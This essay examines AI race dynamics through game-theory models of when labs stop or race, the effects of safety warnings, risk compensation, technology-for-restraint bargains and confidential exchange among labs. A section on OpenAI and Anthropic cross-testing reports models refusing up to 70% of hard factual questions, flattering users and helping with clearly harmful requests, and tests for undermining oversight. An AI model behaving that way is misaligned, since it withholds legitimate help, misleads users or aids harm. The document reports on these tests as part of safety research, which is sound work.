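If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a certain point in every equilibrium, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If there is a delay before the rival finds out, the firm that stops first loses business to a rival that is still advancing, and the danger continues in the meantime. With a long enough delay, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. With short delays, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first, and they overshoot the safe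 stopping point by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

In a simple version of the model, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing forever becomes an equilibrium only if the average delay in news exceeds (*λ* − *α* + *β*)/(*rα*), where *λ* is the rate at which disaster strikes, *r* is the rate at which firms discount future profits, *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. In their example, *λ* is 1, *r* is 0.1, *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.25. If the unit of time is a year, disaster strikes after one year of development on average, and the delay would have to exceed 15 years. If disaster took 20 months on average, the delay would have to exceed seven years. The example suggests that two firms that trust each other to stop could tolerate long delays in news, especially when the danger is great,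 though its numbers are not estimates for AI.

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm suspects its rival may never stop racing. Faster news about the rival's actions then has two opposite effects. A firm that stops first loses less, because a willing rival responds sooner. But a firm also loses less by racing until its rival has proved that it stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops.

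In the same example, suppose each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. With an average monitoring delay of three years, the firms might still stop together or race forever. With a delay of one year, they race forever in every equilibrium. With six months, being the first to stop becomes worthwhile again. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse if labs deeply distrust one another.

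Companies can also learn from a rival's exit. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti cite evidence that drug companies are more likely to drop a project after a rival working on similar technology drops out, even though they are then less likely to lose to a competitor. The companies presumably suspect that the rival found a problem. An AI lab that stopped because of a safety finding might likewise persuade others that the danger was real, but only if they believed that was why it stopped.

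Labs are more likely to slow down temporarily than to stop for good. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Each firm sees its rival's models only after a delay, when the rival deploys them. If the risk of disaster is low, no equilibrium keeps both firms at a safe pace. If the risk is high, such an equilibrium exists however long the delay. At intermediate levels of risk, it exists only if the delay is short, because a long delay lets a firm secretly build a large lead. Racing also remains an equilibrium for every delay in this version, so seeing a rival's models sooner does not guarantee restraint.

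The delay in this model does not quite match the delay at AI labs. In the model, only deployed AI systems create profits or danger, but a real lab can use an unreleased system to speed up its research, and that system could also cause an accident.

The two MIT papers support visibility more than *Racing to the Precipice* does because they analyse a different use of information. In a single contest, a lab can use knowledge of its rival only to decide how much to skimp on safety. In a continuing race, it can also make its own restraint depend on its rival's, which requires some visibility into what the rival is doing. The rival can reveal that it has slowed down without revealing how capable its models are.

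### Warnings that reveal progress

Labs usually reveal some of their capabilities to rivals indirectly, through warnings, scores and products they release for other reasons. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has found a dangerous capability and can prove it. A public warning helps defenders protect themselves. But more advanced labs make such discoveries more often, so a warning also gives competitors reason to think they may be falling behind.

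In Ding's example, 70% of the labs with a dangerous finding are advanced, and a competitor speeds up if it believes a lab is at least 60% likely to be advanced. Advanced labs have the most to lose if a competitor chases them, so only 18% of them publish a warning, compared with 28% of the others. This lowers the advanced share of labs that warn from 70% to exactly 60%, and the competitor speeds up after 61% of warnings.

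On balance, warnings still slightly lower the probability of an accident in this example, by 0.024 percentage points. If labs receive a larger reward for reporting, more of them publish, but the competitor then speeds up every time and the probability rises by 0.077 points. If labs can also warn defenders confidentially, the share of warnings that cause a competitor to speed up drops from 61% to 8%, and the probability of an accident falls by 0.16 points.

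Ding also proves that voluntary warnings reduce the risk on balance if a lab's only reward is a lower chance of an accident that would harm it too. Such a lab would accept the disadvantages of warning only if the protection outweighed the extra racing. The result may not hold if the lab also gains publicity. OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing". If that was even partly right, Anthropic's willingness to publish is weaker evidence that publishing was safe.

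There is some evidence that labs respond to such signals. OpenAI has reported that it began a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, without needing details of the method. Its response to Mythos is harder to interpret. OpenAI soon expanded its own programme for giving defenders access to its models, but that programme had begun in February, and as Ding points out, the public record does not show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

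### Sputnik, the missile gap and ChatGPT

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with two cases from the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American officials had known about the Soviet satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority. After the launch he made speed a higher priority. An American attempt failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958.

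Sputnik showed the United States how far the Soviet Union had got, but not how to build a satellite. The two countries were nearly level, and the public demonstration intensified the race, as the model predicts when the gap is small. But the case provides little evidence about disasters that harm every competitor, because a failed launch mainly harmed the country that attempted it.

The missile gap shows how hidden capabilities can encourage racing. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous build-up by credibly revealing its strength.

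Their own figures cast some doubt on this. The false estimate may have started the build-up, but the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it learned that it was ahead. Producing more missiles of a known type also differs from racing to invent something. The case is better evidence that boasts cannot replace verified information. Khrushchev hoped that the United States would back down if it thought it was far behind, but it did the opposite.

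Like Sputnik, ChatGPT showed the public what a system could do but not how to build it. OpenAI launched it in November 2022, and Google announced a competitor, Bard, the following February. Google could hardly have developed such a system from nothing in ten weeks, so it must already have had most of the technology. Google probably learned more from the launch about how many people wanted a chatbot than about OpenAI's technical lead.

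Evidence of demand enters the models differently. It makes winning more valuable and losing more painful, which raises enmity, and higher enmity reduces safety under all three information conditions. A lab also could not easily keep this evidence secret, because selling a popular product reveals that it is popular. The speed of Google's response does not show whether the company cut back its safety testing. Finding out would require records of what Google had planned before the launch.

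### What differs for companies

The contest models assume that the race ends once, after which the loser cannot catch up. AI companies release a new model every few months, and a company in second place can still earn billions. Two companies shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October 2026, and neither had won permanently. Both enmity and decisiveness may therefore be lower in today's market than in the models, which would favour openness about capabilities. They could rise if the first company to automate its own research gained a lead that no rival could close.

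Companies can also change enmity by agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines a proposal for AI developers to promise a share of any enormous future profits to good causes. This makes winning worth less relative to losing. If the winner gives away half its profits, and the companies consider money spent on those causes 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.9 has the same effect as one of 0.56. If the gap between the top two companies were 0.3 and everyone knew it, the leader's safety would rise from 33% to 53%.

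Another assumption is that a disaster hurts every company equally. Bova and colleagues suggest that this could happen if governments responded by banning the technology. After a smaller accident, customers of the company responsible might move to its competitors. That company would then have more reason to be careful than the models imply, and its competitors would have less reason to care whether it was careful.

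The models also assume that a disaster is never worse for a competitor than losing the race when enmity is at its highest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption in a model of two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. If the states consider a catastrophe bad enough, pausing is in each one's interest. They are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, and they would pause under a wider range of conditions when it is uncertain whether either could succeed. The assumption may be more realistic for companies, since shareholders cannot lose more than their investment, though executives and employees would suffer the catastrophe like everyone else.

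In the basic models, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, but any AI company that deploys a powerful model might cause one. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model so that the loser's safety matters too. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, and both take less care. The risk of disaster rises from 44% to 69% if the loser's choices matter as much as the winner's, assuming that neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 0.9, the maximum capability is 1 and decisiveness is infinite.

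Announcing a strong result can widen or narrow the capability gap it reveals between a company and its rivals. The news may attract investors and staff who make the company stronger, but a competitor can also use it to persuade its own investors to spend more.

People may also respond to rivals in ways the equations leave out. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Domingos and Han in which pairs of people played a simplified AI race. Each round, they chose between slow, safe development and faster, unsafe development. Players' choices did not clearly change when the risk of a setback for a winner who had always played unsafe was raised from 60% to 90%. Their later choices were linked to their rival's previous move, whether they were ahead or behind, and their own first move. These links come from exploratory analysis, and the experiment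 did not vary what players could see, but they suggest that a rival's visible behaviour can matter more to people than the size of the danger.

If a lab reveals its capabilities when the race is not close and hides them when it is, rivals who know this rule will infer from the lab's silence that the race is close, and will respond as if it had published its scores. A lab can avoid this only by deciding what to disclose before it knows where it stands, and keeping to that decision afterwards.

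## Giving rivals safety methods, or technology in exchange for restraint

A lab can tell rivals how to make AI systems safer without revealing how capable its own systems are. The simple case for doing so is that a catastrophe at a careless lab would harm everyone, including the lab that knew how to prevent it. If a rival has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a method would halve that chance, sharing the method removes five percentage points of risk, and the lab that shares it loses little except a selling point.

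The case for giving a rival safety methods assumes that the rival changes nothing else. A rival with safer systems might build more powerful ones, or release them sooner. A leading lab could also offer to share technology for as long as the rival stays out of the most dangerous work.

### When safer systems lead to more risk

Risk compensation means taking more risks because an activity has become safer. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

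The online essay *Notes on risk compensation* applies the idea to a single AI lab, and a comment on it gives a simple example. Other people do an amount of safety work, *S*, and the lab then chooses the capability, *C*, of the system it deploys. The chance of a catastrophe is *C*²/*S*. The lab gains *C* if there is no catastrophe and nothing if there is one, so its average gain is *C*(1 − *C*²/*S*). Its best choice is *C* = √(*S*/3), which makes the chance of a catastrophe one in three whatever the value of *S*. If *S* rises from 3 to 12, the lab doubles *C* from 1 to 2, and the risk stays the same.

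Safety work does reduce the risk if something else limits capability. If the lab's capability cannot exceed 1, raising *S* from 3 to 12 cuts the risk from 33% to 8%. But safety work can also increase the risk. Suppose the lab values life without AI at 1, so that it gains *C* + 1 if there is no catastrophe. It then has more to lose, so it starts out more careful. Raising *S* from 3 to 12 makes it less careful, and the risk rises from 17% to 24%.

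Aviation has gone through both stages. If aeroplanes were still as likely to crash as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once planes were safe enough for ordinary passengers, further improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly.

Competition gives developers more to gain from recklessness. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level in each period. At the top level, it can no longer cause a disaster. Below that, it can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At the middle level, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and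 losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by an amount equal to the enmity between the two states.

In one of their examples, the leader starts at the second level and the laggard at the first. At an enmity of 0.3, both wait if the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. If the laggard then catches up, both deploy only the weaker version. If the chance of disaster is below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version immediately. The table uses their settings to show, for three levels of safety, the total risk that the race ends in disaster.

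| Chance of disaster each time a state deploys its most powerful version | Total risk, enmity 0.3 | Total risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 4% | 24% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

At the lower enmity, a method that cuts the danger of the most powerful version from 22% to 16% quadruples the total risk, because both states stop waiting. Even a cut to 6% leaves the total slightly above its original level. At the higher enmity, the states deploy their most powerful version in all three rows, so every improvement helps. Safety methods therefore help most when rivals would deploy that version anyway. Stafford and colleagues suggest sometimes waiting to share safety research until it makes a large difference, or working on the safety of a weaker version so that states choose it over the stronger one. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries have avoided for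 fear of horrific mistakes. A partial improvement in safety might persuade governments to deploy them while much of the danger remains.

A related 2022 working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research* by Trager, Bova and colleagues, is less pessimistic. In its model, developers choose between combinations of safety and performance. A safety discovery makes each level of performance safer, and developers use some or all of the gain to increase performance. According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which summarises the paper, safety improvements always reduce risk once developers are at a performance boundary, where further performance is too expensive. It adds that a safety improvement can raise total risk in this model, but only under restrictive assumptions that are unlikely to hold in practice.

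The jump in the table is large partly because states have so few options. A small change in danger can move both of them from waiting to full deployment, whereas a real lab can make smaller adjustments. Rivals are more likely to offset only part of a safety improvement by taking more risk, which is consistent with evidence from other fields. Researchers have found a strong effect of this kind among NASCAR drivers, who can win by going slightly faster, but many studies of other activities have found little or none. Rivals also need time to build more powerful systems, and until they do, the safety method makes everyone safer.

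One commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* objected that AI labs were hardly holding back for safety, so they had no caution to give up. This objection weakened in November 2026, when Anthropic postponed training its next model over safety and security concerns. A method that resolved those concerns would presumably let the training start sooner. That could still be good if the method removes more danger than the earlier start adds.

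### Which rival should receive the method

The post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* objects that rivals may not use a shared method. Without regulation, it argues, cautious labs adopt new safety methods and slow down, while reckless labs ignore them and pull ahead. This is a serious problem for methods that take many resources or make a model less useful. A method that took few resources would not slow cautious labs much, and a method that also improved the product would appeal to reckless labs too.

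According to *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of such races, if both the winner and the loser can cause a disaster, policymakers should pay more attention to the most capable developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. In that case, a smaller lab that discovers a useful safety method would do the most good by giving it to the company ahead of it.

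Stafford and colleagues also find that helping a laggard catch up can make a race safer. If enmity is high and the laggard's older technology has a reasonable chance of winning, the laggard will deploy it despite the danger. With the leader's knowledge, the laggard could achieve the same performance more safely. Close races are therefore sometimes safer in this model, whereas they are often the most dangerous in models where a team's knowledge does not make its technology safer. But if the laggard is so far behind that it has given up, help brings it back into the race. Stafford and colleagues warn against using the result as a general reason to narrow gaps, and think reducing enmity may work better.

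### Safety research that also improves capabilities

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of dual-use safety research. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer those people prefer. Researchers intended the method to make models do what people want. It also turned language models into useful chatbots, which earned the labs money that paid for more capable systems.

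Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, call such a side effect a capability externality. It differs from risk compensation, in which a lab takes more risks because its system is safer. Training from human feedback may have had both effects, since more reliable models may have made labs comfortable releasing more capable ones. Researchers disagree about whether the method did more good than harm.

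Careless labs will adopt a safety method without persuasion if it improves their product, but such methods are also the most likely to speed up the race. Sharing a way to detect sabotage by a model is safer because it adds little that most customers would pay for, but a careless lab may not bother to use it. Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of models, falls in between because it could expose a hidden fault but could also show a developer how to make the model more efficient.

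### Open and closed safety research

Labs can use the dual-use argument to justify secrecy that mainly protects their business. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests several commercial motives for keeping safety work private. A lab may want to be the only one that customers consider safe, or the first to comply when regulations tighten. It may also have found a safety method that it considers too expensive to use, and want to avoid questions about why it isn't using it.

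Lab employees differ on how much safety research their companies publish. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI published most of its research on existential risk, while Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled resistance to publishing work that drew attention to such risks. Two Anthropic researchers described a policy that favoured publication. One said in 2023 that the company would publish safety research, though not all of it, even at a commercial cost. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers on generative AI.

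These accounts do not show how much important work remains secret. Evidence of commercial secrecy is clearer in the self-driving car industry. People in that industry, interviewed for a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, said companies were reluctant to share crash data because they treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

When labs keep safety methods secret, one may release a dangerous model that a competitor already knows how to fix. Secrecy also makes labs repeat each other's work, and outside researchers may neglect a problem because they wrongly assume the labs are working on it. It might have the benefit of pushing each lab to build its own safety team, which may understand its methods better than a team that copied them, but a careless lab might not build one.

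Some safety findings should be kept private, at least for a time. Instructions for bypassing a released model's safeguards help attackers immediately. A less common concern is that future models will train on published descriptions of misbehaving AI and learn to behave the same way. A lab can reduce that risk by filtering its own training data, but it cannot make competitors do the same. Neither concern applies to most methods for testing or monitoring models, and the case for publishing those is strong unless they also make models more capable.

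### What nuclear rivals could share

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries could see the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets.

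In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American help to the Soviet Union with three later cases, involving Russia, China and Pakistan. He argues that successful help depends on the complexity of the technology as well as a government's willingness to give it. One country can explain the idea of a simple lock and leave the other to design its own. More advanced locks are built into the weapon's electronics, so helping another country install them may require both sides to discuss how their warheads work. Such discussions depend on long contact between scientists who trust one another, which American and Russian weapons laboratories developed after the Cold War.

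AI safety methods also vary in how much a lab must reveal to pass them on. A lab can describe a procedure for testing models, or a rule for when to stop an experiment, in a few pages. A tool for reading the inner workings of a particular model is harder to share, because the recipient may need details of that model to adapt it. Tests of whether a model can help build biological or nuclear weapons are also hard to share, because writing the questions and judging the answers takes knowledge that governments keep secret.

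Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of working with a rival country on AI safety: the research may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, reveal sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in jointly built software. They conclude that verification (ways to check what another developer is doing) and shared protocols may be particularly suitable areas for cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union did similar work in the Joint Verification Experiment, developing methods to verify limits on nuclear tests. Better verification would also help labs that are willing to slow down if they can see their rivals doing so.

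This conclusion covers only the risks of cooperation, since Bucknall and colleagues did not compare its benefits. Verification may be a safe subject for joint research, but work on another subject might prevent more accidents.

Researchers in the United States and China already work together more than those of any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-authors. The two governments have cooperated much less. They held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not require either side to hand over any technology.

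### Sharing technology in exchange for restraint

A leader that wants rivals to give up the most dangerous research could offer them technology in return. Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a bargain between two states in *The IAEA Solution*. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

In each period, a state can fund research that may produce a discovery. Each discovery brings lasting benefits, and one of them will turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the state that makes it a permanent advantage. Research also sometimes causes a failure that harms both states.

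Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the agreement ends permanently and both states race.

The leader and the laggard can both gain when the leader shares technology in exchange for the laggard's restraint. The leader is certain to finish first. The laggard receives a steady supply of technology without paying for research, and the leader has already tested what it hands over. Both suffer fewer failures because only the leader is experimenting.

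### Why payment can fail

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race seems simpler, but the laggard could take a single large payment and then carry on with its research. If the leader made regular payments instead, the laggard would fall further behind while it did no research. Eventually it would be too far behind to race, and the leader would have no reason to keep paying.

Suppose payments would stop once the gap reached ten discoveries. A laggard nine discoveries behind knows its income is about to end, so it resumes research while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and stops paying at nine, which gives the laggard a reason to resume at eight. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so the two never make a deal. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the gap constant, so the laggard can always return to the race if the leader breaks its promise.

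Stafford and Trager find that sharing works where payment fails mainly when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off. In other cases only payment works. When discoveries are slow, for instance, payments may last so long that the laggard accepts them even though they will eventually end.

### Neither too close nor too far behind

The size of the gap also determines whether either state wants an agreement. If ordinary discoveries bring only small benefits, the lagging state gives up its research once it is far enough behind, even without an agreement. If they bring larger benefits, it keeps researching however far behind it is, so only an agreement can stop the race. But the leader may not think that stopping a distant rival is worth giving up technology.

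In one example, research succeeds in 40% of periods and one discovery in ten is transformative, so a leader working alone needs 25 periods on average. In each later period, the winner's payoff is 1 and the loser's is −4. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses to share because it will probably win anyway. Both accept the bargain only when the gap is two. This result depends on the chosen settings, and other settings allow a wider range of gaps.

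Raising the stakes can make agreement easier. In this example, if the harm from losing is only 1 per period, no gap between the leader and its rival allows an agreement, because the leader is never worried enough to share. But if ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, both sides prefer to break the agreement, and no bargain is possible.

The bargain can survive some cheating. A laggard that secretly continues its research has to fund it and risks a failure that would expose it. Stafford and Trager find that secret research may not be worthwhile when transformative AI is distant or failures would do serious damage. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to hand over one older discovery on each fixed date. This arrangement can collapse through bad luck, because a leader that discovers nothing for a long time runs out of technology to share, and the laggard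 cannot tell whether the leader has run out or broken its promise.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to countries without the bomb. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between states with and without nuclear weapons. The superpowers then added a promise of the "fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in 1968.

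About 40 countries have the industry and knowledge to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. This does not show that the bargain worked, because some countries relied on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection and others may never have wanted their own. The historian Dane Swango also disputes that the treaty was such an exchange. He points out that the United States had not committed to helping states that gave up nuclear weapons, and that it shared technology with some that never signed the treaty.

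The research that Stafford and Trager review is mixed. Several studies found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, as we would expect if the technology is dual-use. One of these studies also found that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. Another study, by Rebecca Davis Gibbons, found that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some countries to join, especially after India's nuclear test in 1974 led suppliers to attach stricter conditions. The evidence that sharing technology can persuade countries to join the treaty is therefore stronger than the evidence that it prevents them from building weapons.

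The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also shows a difficulty with the model. The leader keeps its side of the bargain because the laggard could resume the race, but with nuclear weapons that ability is also the danger. North Korea joined the treaty, later withdrew and built a bomb. The Belfer Center at Harvard describes the treaty as already stressed and under further strain from Russian nuclear threats and the growth of China's and North Korea's arsenals.

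### Could AI labs make this bargain?

Today's AI companies do not fit the conditions well. The leaders are nearly level, and a company that close to first place has little reason to accept second place permanently. A leader would have to offer companies further behind something better than they can already get from open-weight models or by distillation.

These companies also make their money from ordinary progress, which brings them closer to the case where no gap allows an agreement. A company that stopped improving its models would lose customers, even if a rival regularly gave it older methods. States may have more room to bargain, because a government can value access to medicine or industrial technology without needing to sell the leading model.

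It is also hard to decide what the laggard would give up. Nuclear inspectors can look for enriched uranium and plutonium, but no similarly clear line separates useful AI research from dangerous AI research. A bargain could limit training runs or the use of AI to build its successors, and leave other research unrestricted. Stafford and Trager's version allows this, as long as the permitted research does not bring the laggard too close to the breakthrough.

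A leader might prefer to keep its methods secret and offer access to its models over the internet. Stafford and Trager mention this option alongside payment, and it has a similar weakness. The laggard would benefit from the models without learning to build them, so the gap would grow. The leader could then end the service once the laggard was too far behind to respond.

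## Confidential exchange between labs

A lab can warn its rivals about a danger without giving them any technology. Suppose OpenAI finds a prompt that makes several companies' models explain how to grow a dangerous virus. If it publishes the prompt, attackers can use it before the other companies have fixed their models. If it says nothing, the others may learn of the problem only when someone abuses it. OpenAI could instead tell them in confidence. Security researchers report flaws to software maintainers this way, but they rarely compete with those maintainers, whereas OpenAI would be helping its competitors.

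### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The main channel for such warnings is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to exchange three categories of information, which the Forum describes in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The first two columns below follow that description, and the last is an inference from it.

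| Category | Examples | What else a competitor might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data, other ways around safeguards | How the reporting lab's safeguards work |
| Threats | Suspected attackers, their methods, signs of an intrusion | Who uses the lab's products, and how |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattack; acting autonomously | How advanced the lab's models are |

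Reports on capabilities are the most likely to encourage racing. In Ding's model of safety warnings, confidential warnings cause less racing than public ones because they reach defenders but not competitors. In the Forum, however, the recipients are the competitors. If a lab tells five rivals that its unreleased model can carry out cyberattacks, it is informing the companies best able to respond by speeding up.

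The agreement restricts what recipients may do with the information to limit this danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from May 2026, lists nine permitted uses, which all relate to safety or security and do not include making a model more capable. A lab may use a competitor's report to improve its safeguards, detect attackers, design tests or prepare for incidents. It may also generate training data from the report to correct a known safety gap in its own model.

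Such limits are easier to enforce for files than for ideas. A company can keep a collection of jailbreaks on a separate server that only its safety team can open, but a manager who learns that a competitor's model has become very good at finding software flaws will still know it when planning next year's budget. The Forum's public descriptions mention no penalty for misusing information. Felstead (2025) remarked in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that very few details of how the exchange works were public.

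So far the Forum has restricted the exchange to its members. That excludes Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Mistral and all the Chinese developers, as well as governments and independent researchers. The three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's review in July 2026 (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) are all non-members. If less careful developers cause most of the accident risk, safety warnings are not reaching some of the companies that need them most. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. This would spread the warnings further, but more people could leak them.

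The Frontier Model Forum has said little about what the exchange has achieved. According to its February *Progress Update*, members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use prompts", requests that could serve legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. In May the Forum called the first year's results "promising" and said that shared information had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

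Neither update gives the number of reports, how many members contributed, or how quickly recipients fixed their models. The Forum needs to keep the details of jailbreaks secret because they would help attackers, but it could publish summary figures without that risk, such as how many of the shared jailbreaks worked on a recipient's model and the median time before they stopped working. Anthropic already publishes similar figures for the software flaws it reports, even though they show that maintainers have patched only a small share.

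### Joint action against distillation

Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working together against Chinese distillation. Their cooperation could reveal copying that no company would notice by itself. If a copier needs 300,000 answers and collects 100,000 from each lab through hundreds of accounts, each lab may see only some busy customers. The labs could discover that the accounts belong together by comparing payment details or the wording of questions.

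Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, described distillation as a security threat in testimony to Congress in June (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He argued that it copies a model's abilities but not its safeguards. Groups linked to foreign states could then use those abilities against the United States, and any criminal could do the same if the copier releases its model openly.

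The labs also have a commercial reason to act together, because preventing copying protects their prices as well as their safeguards. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that supports the effort, notes that many leading Chinese models are cheaper than American ones or free.

Blocking copiers can serve both safety and commercial purposes, so the commercial motive does not refute the safety argument. But the two purposes would lead to different policies. If the labs were concerned only with safety, they would concentrate on questions about hacking, biology and other dangerous subjects, and would treat careless American copiers the same as Chinese ones. To protect revenue, they would also pursue a company that copied a model's ability to write marketing emails. Bloomberg described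 an effort to catch Chinese competitors who break the labs' terms of service, which is closer to a policy for protecting revenue. The safety benefit also depends on whether the copiers are less careful than the labs they copy, and on how much blocking slows them down. Kimi K3.1 Pro narrowed the gap with American models after the labs had tightened their defences, so the delay may be short.

Distillation is also an unusually easy subject for labs to cooperate on, because they lose money if they ignore it and reporting it is not very embarrassing. Their willingness to share information about it is weak evidence that they would tell each other about a failure of their own safety tests.

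### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. Each lab gave the other access through its ordinary API, without sharing model weights, and relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

In OpenAI's tests, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. On hard factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. The OpenAI models refused much less often but gave more false answers.

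Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining human oversight. It found o3 and o4-mini at least as well behaved as its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users.

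The exercise gave each company a list of weaknesses that its own tests might have missed. Felstead cites this as a main reason for cross-testing, since a lab that designs both a model and its tests can have the same blind spot in each. The results are less useful for ranking the two companies. Each lab knew its own models better and had designed its tests around them, and the simulations may not predict how the models behave with real users. The labs also tested only models that were already on sale, so the exercise could not have stopped a dangerous release.

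That same August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI staff had broken its terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. Two companies can therefore cooperate on testing while openly disputing something else, if they can separate access for testing from general access.

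### Who pays for a warning

A lab that receives a warning can improve its product without doing the work of finding the weakness. The lab that sends the warning has done that work, admits that its own model had the same weakness, and gives up the chance to advertise a safer model. Suppose that each of six labs finds one jailbreak every quarter that also works on the others' models. A lab that reports its jailbreak loses 3 units, and each of the other labs gains 1. If all six report, each gains 5 units and loses 3, for a net gain of 2. But a lab that keeps quiet while the others report gains 5 and loses nothing. If every lab reasons this way, none will report, and all will miss the net gain of 2.

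Labs that deal with each other repeatedly can do better, because they can exclude a member that contributes nothing. If a lab values each quarter at 90% of the one before, honest membership is worth 20 units in total, while a lab that others catch and exclude after one quarter gets only 5. But a lab with nothing to report looks the same as a lab that is hiding something. If the others catch a lab that is hiding something with probability *q* each quarter, hiding is worth 5/[1 − 0.9(1 − *q*)]. At a 10% chance of detection, that is about 26, more than the 20 from honesty. Honesty is better only when the chance of detection exceeds one in six.

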